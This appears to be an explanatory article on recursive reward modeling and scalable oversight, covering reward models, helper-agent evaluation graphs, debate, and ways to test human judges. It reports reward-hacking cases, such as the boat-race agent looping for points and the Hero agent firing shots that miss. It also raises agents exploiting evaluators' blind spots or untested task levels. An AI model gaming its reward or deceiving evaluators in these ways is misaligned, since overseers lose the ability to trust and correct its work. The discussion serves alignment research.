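# Recursive reward modeling: the tree of helper agents and its grounding in direct human feedback

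## Reward modeling and the limit of unaided human judgment

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI agents on tasks whose results people cannot judge well unaided. Agents already trained on easier tasks help a person judge the agent in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the method as an answer to the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Jan Leike, the first author, described it more concretely in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). At that time the recursive part was only an idea, but plain reward modeling, on which it depends, already worked.

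### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the agent so that it earns more reward. Games have a built-in score, but most work that people want done does not, and a hand-written substitute can fail badly. In the interview, Leike gave the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for the points it collected from buoys along the track. The agent found a small lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there, collecting points without ever finishing the race.

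Reward modeling replaces a hand-written reward function with a learned one. People look at pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its score for any new output serves as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent practiced while the training algorithm pushed it toward whatever the reward model currently scored highly. In the second, software picked pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The researchers asked for comparisons because people find it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving them numerical scores.

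The reward model turns scores into predicted preferences with a short formula. Write r(x) for the score of output x:

P(x preferred to x') = exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(x'))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. If the reward model gives one summary of a news article a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. A gap of 3 points would make it 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

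Fitting the model means adjusting r until its predictions match what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first summary and 1.31 if the person picked the second, which had the lower predicted probability. If people pick the first summary three times in four, the fitted scores end up about 1.1 points apart, which is the natural logarithm of 3. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and Leike's team assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap between the scores.

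The method takes little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour, without a hand-written reward function. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Reward models later became a regular part of how companies train language models. Lambert now describes them as one of several stages. The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, handles problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, while reward models are still used where no program can.

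### Two assumptions and an exception

Leike and colleagues state that their proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that this is plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning has done well with concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, given enough labeled examples. They grant that learned models still fail on inputs designed to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data.

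Reward modeling depends more on the other assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean that judging takes less labor or fewer insights, or it could mean something closer to the formal sense in computer science. For example, checking that a proposed round trip visits every point of a network exactly once is quick, while finding such a trip can take exponentially long with the best known methods. In the interview, Leike said he can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip, though he could not do one himself. If the assumption holds, a user can train an agent past the user's own ability. Imitation does not easily allow this, since even a perfect copy of a person performs only as well as that person.

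Leike and colleagues note that the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one fails for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an agent reads a four-hundred-page contract and answers "yes" when asked whether the supplier may raise its prices. Checking that answer takes as much work as answering the question from scratch, because the agent has given no reasoning to check. They suggest asking for an explanation too, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

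In the contract example, this works well when the answer is "yes", because the agent can cite the clause and the person can read it. A "no" is harder to check, because showing that no such clause exists means going through the entire contract, and the explanation could skip a page without the reader noticing. The remedy therefore preserves the assumption when a good answer has a short justification, but otherwise shifts the difficulty to checking the explanation.

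### Where unaided judgment runs out

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling a picture. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. In a third kind of task, people cannot judge the result even after seeing it, because the behavior is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. Reward modeling works for the first two kinds of task but not the third.

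Small versions of the problem had already appeared in the 2017 experiments. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on simulated feedback computed from the real score eventually came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. When trained on feedback from human raters, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Christiano and colleagues also dropped the standard robot tasks' penalty for large joint torques, because raters could not see torques on video.

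Leike and colleagues list outcomes that people would struggle to judge unaided. These are outcomes that are extremely technical (machine code), very complex (a corporate network, a folded protein), high-dimensional (the internal activations of a neural network), slow to show their effects (a new gene in an existing ecosystem) or unfamiliar for any other reason. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some tasks of this kind "beyond human scale" and give economic policy as an example. Several years of growth figures reveal something about whether a policy worked, but an agent learns very slowly from feedback that takes years. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous language-model systems fail, notes that agents now in use may also act faster than a person can review their work.

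People tend to give an answer when asked to compare two outputs, even if they can't follow them, and the reward model is fitted to that answer like any other. Suppose one of two programs contains a security hole, and four reviewers in five prefer it because its code looks tidier. The fitted reward model then scores that program about 1.4 points higher, the natural logarithm of 4. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the 1.4 more precise but wouldn't correct the reviewers' mistake. Random errors average out over many raters, but a shared blind spot does not, and the agent is then trained to exploit it, which is one way reward hacking arises.

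### A chain of helpers

Leike and colleagues propose to give the person help, and to take the help from agents that reward modeling has already produced. In its simplest form the proposal is a chain:

1. Train agent A(1) by ordinary reward modeling, on a task that the user can judge alone.
2. Train agent A(2) on a harder task. A(1) helps the user judge A(2)'s outputs, and the user's verdicts train the reward model for A(2).
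3. Continue in the same way, so that A(k-1) always helps the user judge A(k).

The user makes the final judgment of A(k)'s work. A(k-1) may help by summarizing, finding background information, interpreting A(k)'s internals, or solving a smaller problem the user has separated out, but it does not do A(k)'s task. The top agent, which does the work people want, is the main agent, and the agents below it are helper agents. A human judgment made using the helpers' reports is an assisted evaluation. Levels are numbered from the bottom, so people judge level 1 agents unaided and level 2 agents with help from level 1 agents.

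"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons of short video clips, but reading 900 pairs of novels would take about 35 years at one book a week. So a helper agent summarizes the plot and the characters' development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose, and the user compares two novels mostly using those reports. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires producing far less text, and most educated people could do it.

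A single link in the chain of helpers may not get the user far here. The user can check a spelling report with one sample page and a dictionary, but checking a plot summary of a four-hundred-page book is nearly as much work as reading the book. The summarizer may well need its own helper, adding another link to the chain, before anyone can train it properly.

The chain can keep growing only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. If judging is easier than producing at every link, the tasks get easier at each step down until a person can handle them. Going up, the user does less of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to agents already trusted to some degree. Leike and colleagues compare the result they hope for to a proof by induction, in which the user vouches for A(1) directly and each trustworthy agent then makes the next one trustworthy.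 The comparison holds only if mistakes do not build up along the chain. They leave that question open and warn that the research direction as a whole may fail. They also expect that practice would be messier than a strict sequence. It might make more sense to train all the agents together, and a single model could even fill every role.

In the interview Leike replaced the chain with a big tree, or more generally a directed acyclic graph, in which nodes are joined by one-way links that never loop back. (A loop would let an agent help judge its own judge.) Each agent can then have several helpers. In his example, a chip designer's work gets a separate helper for each property of the chip that matters to the user. One requirement was that the graph have "a bottom level where the human can just look at what's going on" and give feedback directly. Without such a level, every verdict would depend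 on a report whose reliability depends on another verdict, and what people want would never enter the system. Grounding is the dependence of the whole evaluation graph on judgments that people can make directly and reliably, and leaf tasks are the tasks at the bottom of the graph.

### Iterated amplification and debate

Two other proposals from 2018 address the same limit. Iterated amplification, described by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, trains an agent to predict the answers that a person reaches with the help of copies of that agent. The person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy and combines the replies into an answer. The person and the copies together do a little better than one copy alone, so the training target keeps improving as the agent does. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the agent learned almost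 as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-coded program stood in for the person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

In debate, two competing agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge rewards the one that said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the agents debate where to go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports beforehand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) brings debate closer to reward modeling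 by treating it as a way to produce reward labels when the answer comes from a model stronger than its judge.

It was unclear from the start how recursive reward modeling related to similar proposals. When *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the DeepMind proposal on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Wei Dai asked whether it was a subset of Paul Christiano's plans, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Leike was not entirely sure. He counted recursive reward modeling, debate and the Go program AlphaGo as instances of amplification, and said it was not obvious to him what wouldn't count. Christiano replied with a narrower definition, in which iterated amplification alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among copies of it, and training an efficient agent from the stronger result. Recursive reward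 modeling fits that definition, and Christiano understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Debate does not strictly fit, although he and Geoffrey Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

The clearest practical difference is that iterated amplification, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built it, has a person divide the question itself, while recursive reward modeling divides only the judging. The person's way of reasoning shapes the answer in amplification, whereas the main agent in recursive reward modeling may use any method that produces results the user approves. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning step by step might yield agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but that this approach might not be economically competitive. Leike also said in the interview that OpenAI and the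 research group Ought, which were pursuing related schemes, focused on answering questions, while his team wanted to train agents that act in the world.

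## Dividing one evaluation among helper agents

Someone has to decide what the helpers in an evaluation graph should report on. In Leike's chip example from the Future of Life Institute interview, the main agent produces a schematic too large for even a chip design expert to take in fully. The user can still say which properties of the chip matter, such as how many calculations it does per second and how hot it runs.

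### From a chip to a graph

Each of those properties becomes a criterion with its own helper. The speed helper could return a predicted benchmark result for the finished chip, and the heat helper could return a report on its thermal properties. The user reads these reports instead of the schematic and combines them into feedback for the chip designer.

The thermal document, like the plot summary of a novel, may itself be too hard to check without help. Leike therefore asks how he would evaluate the document, as he did with the chip, and the answer gives him new criteria and new helpers. He repeats this down each branch until he reaches a leaf task, which is one he already knows how to do or judge.

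Leike did not fill in the lower part of the chip's graph. A finished version for a phone chip might look like this, with battery life as an extra criterion and made-up leaf tasks:

```
Chip design (main agent)
├─ Speed report ......... a person reruns the benchmark
├─ Heat report
│  ├─ Power table ....... a person checks rows in a simulator
│  └─ Cooling summary ... a person checks the phone's specification
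└─ Battery report
   └─ Power table ....... a person checks rows in a simulator
```

People who judge a heat report can consult the power table, which lists how many watts each part of the chip draws, and the cooling summary, which gives the report's assumptions about the phone's case.

People therefore evaluate agents at every level of the graph, but they do so without help only at the leaves. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below, with assistance from other teams. The user is involved at every rank, from teaching individual employees their jobs to instructing the chief executive.

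The user plans such a graph from the top down and trains it from the bottom up. In the phone example, the user first trains the helpers for speed, power and cooling. Once happy with them, the user trains the heat and battery helpers, and finally the chip designer.

### The work itself stays whole

One agent designs the whole chip, and the branches of this graph only concern how people evaluate the design.

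In recursive reward modeling, decomposition "only happens on the evaluation", as Leike explained in the comments under Vika's announcement. A reader had asked how the scheme would treat the question "what is 1+2+3+4?", imagining that one agent would split it into 1+2 and 3+4 and a last step would add the two results. Leike replied that this sounded like a different approach, imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the main agent could reach the answer 10 by any method, and a helper might point the user to the line of the agent's working most likely to contain a mistake.

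Mistakes have different effects under the two schemes. If an agent in the reader's version returns 6 for 3+4, the final answer comes out as 9. If a helper in recursive reward modeling misreports, the answer being evaluated stays the same but gets the wrong reward, and training then pushes the main agent in the wrong direction on later questions of that kind.

Many current agents divide their work. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes training agents to hand subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can spawn further copies. The model itself chooses how many subtasks to create and what goes in them. A diagram of such an agent planning a trip looks much like the chip graph, but its links show that one agent did part of another's job, not that it helped people judge the other agent. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split tasks, solve the pieces and evaluate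 them. The researchers report that each of these abilities needed its own training signal, so an agent that learns to divide work well doesn't automatically learn to judge it well. They trained the evaluating part against outcomes they could verify.

### Shared helpers and loops

In a tree, unlike in a chain, each agent can have several helpers, but each helper serves only one agent above it. The phone chip's graph is drawn as a tree, so the power table appears in it twice.

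Training two identical power-table helpers would waste human effort, so the user would train one and use it for both the heat report and the battery report. The graph is then no longer a tree, because one node has two parents, but it is still a directed acyclic graph. One set of human comparisons now serves both branches, but an error in the shared power table would mislead the user about heat and battery life at the same time.

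If helpers' reports are judged against each other in a loop, wrong reports can earn full reward. In the chip example, the power table depends on the temperature because hot chips leak more current, and the temperature depends on the power. Suppose people judged the power table by whether it fits the heat report, and the heat report by whether it fits the power table. A pair of reports that gives 5 watts and 60 degrees would pass, and so would a pair that gives 9 watts and 90 degrees. Both pairs would earn full reward, though at most one describes the real chip.

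However carefully people make judgments in this loop, they can only observe whether two agents agree. Removing one link in the loop fixes this. A person checks the power table at one stated temperature against a simulator, and the checked table then helps people judge the heat report. The check on the table brings in information about the actual chip.

Leike returned to this in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), using software as the example. One language model writes an entire codebase, and another looks for bugs in it. Sometimes the only way to prove that a bug exists is to write a complicated test case, and checking the test case for bugs may take another assistant. Leike advised being clear about which parts are evaluation and which are building the codebase, and breaking down the dependencies so that they are acyclic. He thought some ways of doing this were better than others,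 and that the acyclic ones define the space of tasks people can supervise.

Evaluation of code can easily become circular. Suppose a program counts as correct because it passes its test, and the test counts as correct because the program passes it. If the agents that wrote them both read 04/05 as April 5, but the customer meant May 4, the program will pass the test despite the error. To catch it, a person who knows what the customer meant has to check either the program or the test.

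### Levels

The same talk sorts tasks into levels by the help people need to judge them. They need no help on level 1 and a level 1 assistant on level 2. On level 3 they need a level 2 assistant, whose own work they could judge only with a level 1 assistant.

A task's level depends on what sort of evidence people need to judge it. The codebase belongs on level 2 if people can confirm a bug report themselves. People are not good at finding every bug in a large program, but if an assistant says that a certain input makes a certain line misbehave, a programmer can check. If the proof of the bug is a complicated test case, people need a level 1 assistant to judge the test case, so the bug-finder moves up to level 2 and the same codebase moves up to level 3.

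In a graph with many branches, the rule is to take the highest level among an agent's helpers and add one:

level(agent) = 1 + the highest level among its helpers, or 1 if it has none

The phone chip's power table is on level 1, the heat report on level 2 and the chip designer on level 3, even though one of the designer's helpers, the speed helper, is only on level 1. The rule also gives a test for loops, because an evaluation graph can have levels only if it has no loops. If the heat and power helpers depend on each other, each must be at least one level above the other, which is impossible.

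In practice people may not know which level a task is on, which Leike called a core open problem in the 2023 talk. They might treat a task as level 2 when it has flaws that no level 1 assistant can help them see. A capable agent might understand the levels better than its trainers do. Leike worried that it could recognize a level 4 task in a training setup built for level 3, and learn that it can get away with anything on such tasks. When an audience member asked why not stop at level 2, he agreed that level 2 alone would get people very far.

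### Plans, objections and replies

In the forum reply, Leike also described a helper that names the largest weakness in the main agent's plan instead of reporting on one aspect of it. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If the verdict is pass or fail, the main agent wins when the plan passes and the helper wins when it fails.

Leike and colleagues connect this game to formal logic. Write φ(x) for the statement "the user passes plan x". Plain reward modeling is like looking for a plan that makes the statement true:

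∃x φ(x), or "there is a plan x that passes"

With a helper, the verdict also depends on the objection y, and the statement becomes:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is a plan x such that, for every objection y, the verdict is pass"

An invented example shows what the second formula requires. It has two plans for the phone chip and three possible objections, and the entries are the verdicts the user would give after looking into each objection.

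| | "It is too slow" | "It runs too hot" | "It costs too much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | pass | fail | pass |
| Plan B | pass | pass | pass |

The statement is true because plan B's row has no failures. A user without help would have to work through the table. In the game, an ideal main agent proposes plan B. If it proposed plan A, an ideal helper would reply that the chip runs too hot. In either case, the user judges only one entry. With a thousand plans and a thousand objections, the table has a million entries, and the user still judges only one.

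A further level adds a reply z to the objection:

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z)

Every objection to the plan must now have an answer that satisfies the user. This helps when people can't assess the objection unaided. For example, a bug report may rest on a complicated test case, and the reply might be that the test case contains an error. Leike described much the same idea more plainly in 2023, using research as the example. Level 2 covers research with no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. Level 3 covers research that nobody can refute with other research that is itself free of such flaws.

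Computer scientists study this pattern as the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes. If plans and objections have limited length and the final check is quick, questions of the form ∃x φ(x) make up the class NP, which includes the round-trip problem. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" gives a class that most researchers believe is strictly larger, even though the final check stays just as quick. Leike and colleagues say that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only finitely many switches, which they take as a sign that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general space of tasks.

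Leike was more reserved in the 2023 talk. Some problems that computers can solve lie outside the polynomial hierarchy, and he found it very plausible that many real tasks lie on none of his levels. The method would not apply directly to those tasks, but it might still produce an idea, on a level people can check, for aligning AI systems on tasks that people can't evaluate.

Christiano accepted the comparison in the forum thread but called it loose. The classes of the hierarchy assume that whoever picks x or y makes the best possible choice, while a trained agent only makes the best choice it can. If the helper facing plan A objects to the cost instead of the heat, the user passes plan A, and "for every objection" becomes "for the objection that this helper came up with". The user can't tell whether the plan is sound or the helper missed a fatal flaw, because the plan withstood an objection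 in either case. The formula therefore describes what the method could reach with perfect training at every level, and real systems will fall short of that by an amount the formula does not predict.

### The aspect nobody checks

Unlike an objection, which can be about anything, a list of criteria covers only what is on it. Leike and colleagues say an evaluation must be divided exhaustively, because the new agent might optimize a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. The phone chip's graph has no helper for manufacturing cost, so a designer rewarded for speed, heat and battery life has no reason to avoid an expensive material that improves all three. The result may be worse than arbitrary, because training will tend to sacrifice a neglected aspect that competes with the listed ones.

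Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured something close to this. Each training question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a separate language model checked the answer against each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with an accurate checker, then asked three leading AI models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

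On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, which gave 90.2% of the weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or to whether its claims were true. People can list the facts that an answer about a drug should include, but they can hardly list all the ways it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Replacing a weak checker with the strong one roughly halved the loss of overall quality.

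Mahmoud and colleagues report only a correlation between the rubrics' makeup and the decline, and both comparisons used AI judges instead of people. Their setup also scored a flat list of criteria with a fixed formula, whereas in recursive reward modeling a person weighs the reports and can mark down an answer for a fault that no criterion mentions. This safeguard helps with a short medical answer, which the person can read, but much less with a chip schematic, which the person sees almost entirely through the reports.

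The objection game suggests a way to do without a complete list. *RLAC* (2025) uses the fact that an output meets every criterion if it meets the one it does worst on. If R(c) is 1 when the output meets criterion c and 0 when it does not, the product of R(c) over all the criteria equals the smallest R(c). So the researchers trained a critic to name the one criterion that the output most likely fails, and an external validator checked only that criterion. The critic got the reward if the output failed, and the writing model got it otherwise.

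For eight-sentence biographies, the validator was a program that compared claims with Wikipedia. The writing model reached a factual precision of 0.889 with 76,800 validator calls, while a method that checked every claim reached 0.867 with 438,949. The method also had the best average scores in the comparison on programming tasks, where nobody could list all the test cases in advance. It needs a good critic instead of a complete list of things to check, and a validator that can rule on any point the critic raises. Wikipedia is enough to check a date of birth, but for a chip the validator would be a person with further helpers.

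Other methods try to fix the list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to improve machine-written criteria and repair their defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's mistakes during training, while keeping the rubric's original intent fixed. Repairs before training can only address gaps that someone or something anticipated, whereas revision during training also catches gaps that emerge when the model exploits them, as long as whatever checks for mistakes can detect them.

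### Who draws the graph

In the interview, the host asked whether breaking evaluations down would scale, since doing it seemed to require a very competent person or agent. Leike expected human experts to write the divisions by hand at first, since they can say what matters in a task. He guessed that this would be enough for a lot of tasks, at a depth of about three to five.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, gives an idea of how much work it takes to divide an evaluation. For each of 20 research papers, the team worked with one of the paper's original authors to write a tree of requirements, splitting them until they estimated that an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 leaves in all, or about 416 per paper. The trees range from 94 to 2,551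 nodes. The team designed them so that meeting all the requirements under a node means meeting the node itself, which is the exhaustiveness that Leike and colleagues ask for. These trees are used to grade finished work, and their nodes are requirements rather than the helper agents of an evaluation graph, so they show how much work the division takes but not how much training the helpers would need.

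The number of helpers grows quickly with depth. If every report needs three helpers, five levels of helpers below the main agent come to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243, or 363 helpers. Sharing helpers between branches would greatly reduce the number, so large evaluation graphs would probably not be pure trees.

Agents can also write such trees. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes an automated research system in which an agent writes the tree of requirements for replicating a paper. To keep the tree manageable, the agent expands it one layer at a time and stops at a node when its weight in the total score drops below a threshold or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unlike Leike's stopping rule, this one depends on how much a requirement counts, not on whether a person could judge it. The tree may therefore end in leaves that nobody can check, and an evaluation graph that ended there would not be grounded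 in direct human feedback.

Leike expected that some tasks would eventually be so far beyond people that no one would know how to divide the evaluation. An agent would then be trained with recursive reward modeling to propose a division, and people would judge whether the proposal was good. In 2019 he called this "very, very far future stuff".

Leike and colleagues had already sketched in 2018 how people might judge a proposed division of an evaluation. A second agent criticizes the division by naming aspects it leaves out. A person would struggle to confirm that a list of forty criteria for a phone chip is complete, because they would have to rule out every possible omission. But if the critic says that nobody is checking whether the chip survives a drop, the person can see at once that this is missing and that it matters.

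The critic can only raise considerations it thinks of, and the person has to recognize that they matter. Leike and colleagues also mention a fallback of scoring the proposed division by what happens later in the real world. A division that left out drops would score badly once phones began to break. This feedback is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to have thought of drops beforehand.

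## The lowest level: tasks a person can judge directly

Every reward in an evaluation graph ultimately depends on its leaf tasks, so it matters whether people can judge those tasks or only believe they can.

### What a leaf task requires

The phone chip's power table, whose rows a person checks in a simulator, makes a good leaf task if it meets four conditions:

1. The person can see everything that bears on the verdict.
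2. The person needs no other agent's report to reach the verdict.
3. Different people reach the same verdict, and it is correct wherever anyone can find out the truth.
4. People can repeat the judgment often enough to train a reward model on it.

An example from the Future of Life Institute interview shows why people need to see the results they judge. In the Atari game Hero, players score points by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model counted this as a hit, so the agent kept doing it. People could see that the spider was still alive and could correct the reward model with further feedback. If the screen had not shown the spider, they would also have thought the shot had hit.

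How many judgments a person can make depends on how long each one takes. The 900 comparisons used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip took under an hour. They would have taken 225 hours at fifteen minutes each, the limit PaperBench set for grading each of its smallest requirements.

Agreement between people is easy to measure but says little about whether they are right. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

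P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Two people who judge yes-or-no questions independently will agree on 82% of them if each is right 90% of the time, but also if each is right only 10% of the time. Real judges often share blind spots, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum error rate. If two people disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%.

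People can also feel able to judge something that they can't. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference in a bibliography. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so only a search of the literature can settle the question. The paper cites an audit which found that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Checking a reference is therefore a leaf task for a person with access to a library database, but not for the same person with only the paper.

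### Testing the judges without an answer key

For many tasks, nobody has the right answers to check people's verdicts against. In the 2023 talk, Leike wanted test tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge directly, and have known answers. These requirements conflict because a real task that people can't judge usually has no known answer.

A person can sometimes judge a task by its outcome, as when a programmer runs a piece of code to see if it works. Leike points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that this often isn't an option. For example, it is dangerous to test whether an agent's actions would harm someone by letting the agent carry them out.

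His preferred solution in 2023 was a randomized controlled trial with deliberately flawed answers, an idea he credited to his colleague William Saunders. It works like this:

1. Take a real question and its answer, such as something a user asked ChatGPT.
2. Have a person or an AI system introduce a flaw into a copy of the answer.
3. Show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random, and ask whether it contains the flaw and where.
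4. Let some reviewers work alone and others with an AI assistant, and compare their results.

It is enough to know that the flawed copy is worse than the original, without knowing how good the original was. Including the originals guards against reviewers who are suspicious of every answer. A reviewer who rejects everything in a set of 100 flawed copies and 100 originals catches all 100 flaws but also rejects all 100 originals.

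Leike proposed the trial to measure how much assistants help, but the results from reviewers who work alone can also show whether a task belongs at the lowest level. If these reviewers often miss the planted flaws, people can't judge the task unaided.

The design depends on planted flaws resembling real ones. An audience member objected that adding a flaw may change the style or statistics of the text, so that reviewers learn to spot the editing instead of the mistake. Leike agreed that the flaws should come from a natural distribution and that this could be hard to arrange. He was particularly concerned about AI assistants, which might recognize text that an AI system was asked to add a flaw to. When Jacob Steinhardt asked how strong the model that plants the flaws should be, Leike suggested making it as strong as the assistant, so that the assistant can understand the flaw. However, an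 assistant that strong also has a good sense of what flaws such a model would invent.

Flaws planted by people have a different weakness: they may be easy to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022) found that machine-written critiques helped reviewers find more flaws in summaries. Some were ordinary summaries by people and by models, and others had been written by people to be misleading. When someone at the talk asked whether the planted flaws were less subtle than the natural ones, Leike acknowledged that people may have introduced easy ones.

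One remedy he mentioned is to discard every planted flaw that unaided people notice. The remaining flaws are a hard test for assistants, but they are useless for finding leaf tasks because unaided reviewers score badly on them by design. In 2024 he also described adversarial evaluations, in which researchers train a model to produce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

Sandwiching uses experts' judgments instead of planted flaws to check the results. The name refers to an AI model that sits between non-experts and experts, because it could do better on a task than the non-experts but in ordinary use performs well below the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) builds a research program on this design, which it credits to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. In an inner loop, the non-experts use some method of supervision to try to get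 reliable work out of the model and to build justified confidence that they have succeeded. In an outer loop, the researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want in plain language for an AI system to build. The method succeeds if supervision by non-experts produces results as good as supervision by experts. The researchers note that judging a complete software system would be expensive, and that evaluators could easily mistake coding errors for a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

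Sandwiching also shows whether a task is a leaf task for a given group of people. If unaided non-experts usually reach the same verdicts as experts, the cheaper non-experts can judge the task. Sandwiching uses naturally occurring errors, which is an advantage over planted flaws, but it works only where trustworthy experts exist. Leike said in 2024 that at some point there will be nobody left to hire who can provide better labels. Planted flaws still work then, so the two methods complement each other.

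### Not knowing a task's level

These tests are better at showing that a task is not a leaf task than at showing that it is. Suppose unaided reviewers catch all 300 planted flaws. If they missed 1% of such flaws on average, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true miss rate is probably below 1%. But this applies only to flaws like the planted ones. A task that belongs on level 1 when reviewers check for spelling mistakes and broken code may belong on level 3 because of a security hole that nobody imagined.

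Leike suggested in 2023 that users might decide for each task how far to trust an assistant, and evaluate its work recursively with some probability. For example, a user could fully check one heat report in ten, using all the helpers below it. If 5% of the reports contain an error that a full check would find, the user will find one faulty report in every 200 on average. Checking more often won't reveal errors that even a full check can't find.

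It is uncertain whether people can directly judge research on AI alignment, the task Leike most wanted to supervise. He argued that such research must be easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise people couldn't convince each other of good ideas and would each have to arrive at them separately. But ideas can spread because they are convincing rather than because they are right. Leike himself raised a similar objection, that an AI system trained on people's approval has an incentive to propose research that looks good to them but contains a fundamental flaw they would struggle to find.

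### Tasks without a clear leaf

For some tasks, no leaf task measures what matters most. In the 2019 interview, Leike gave the example of an agent that writes a really good book of moral philosophy. People could judge how much the book adds to the existing literature, whether it is interesting and whether it makes intuitive sense. But he said that to make progress in moral philosophy, he would have to change his own values in the right direction, and he did not know how to evaluate whether a change did that.

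A fantasy novel is hard to evaluate mainly because it is long. If readers enjoy it after reading it in full, they can hardly be wrong about that. A book of moral philosophy poses a different problem. It may be valuable because it corrects its readers' present judgments, so using those judgments as the standard puts it at a disadvantage. Many readers in a slaveholding society would have given a book arguing against slavery a low score for intuitive sense. Helpers could summarize the argument and check its logic, but they could not supply a standard to replace those readers' judgments.

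Leike thought that recursive reward modeling is probably not well suited to tasks like writing a book of moral philosophy, because moral philosophy has no later results to judge it by, unlike economic policy, whose effects appear after some years. The evaluation graph for such a book could still have leaf tasks, but the agent would learn to write original, interesting and plausible books that might or might not be right.

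### Does the base have to be human?

Leike puts people at the base because the method aims to produce an agent that behaves as its user intends. Leike and colleagues note that the environment alone does not determine what the user intends. One user may want a fast phone and another may want one that stays cool, and a simulator cannot be used to determine which of these a given user prefers. In 2023 Leike said he wanted machines to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation so that people could focus on expressing their preferences.

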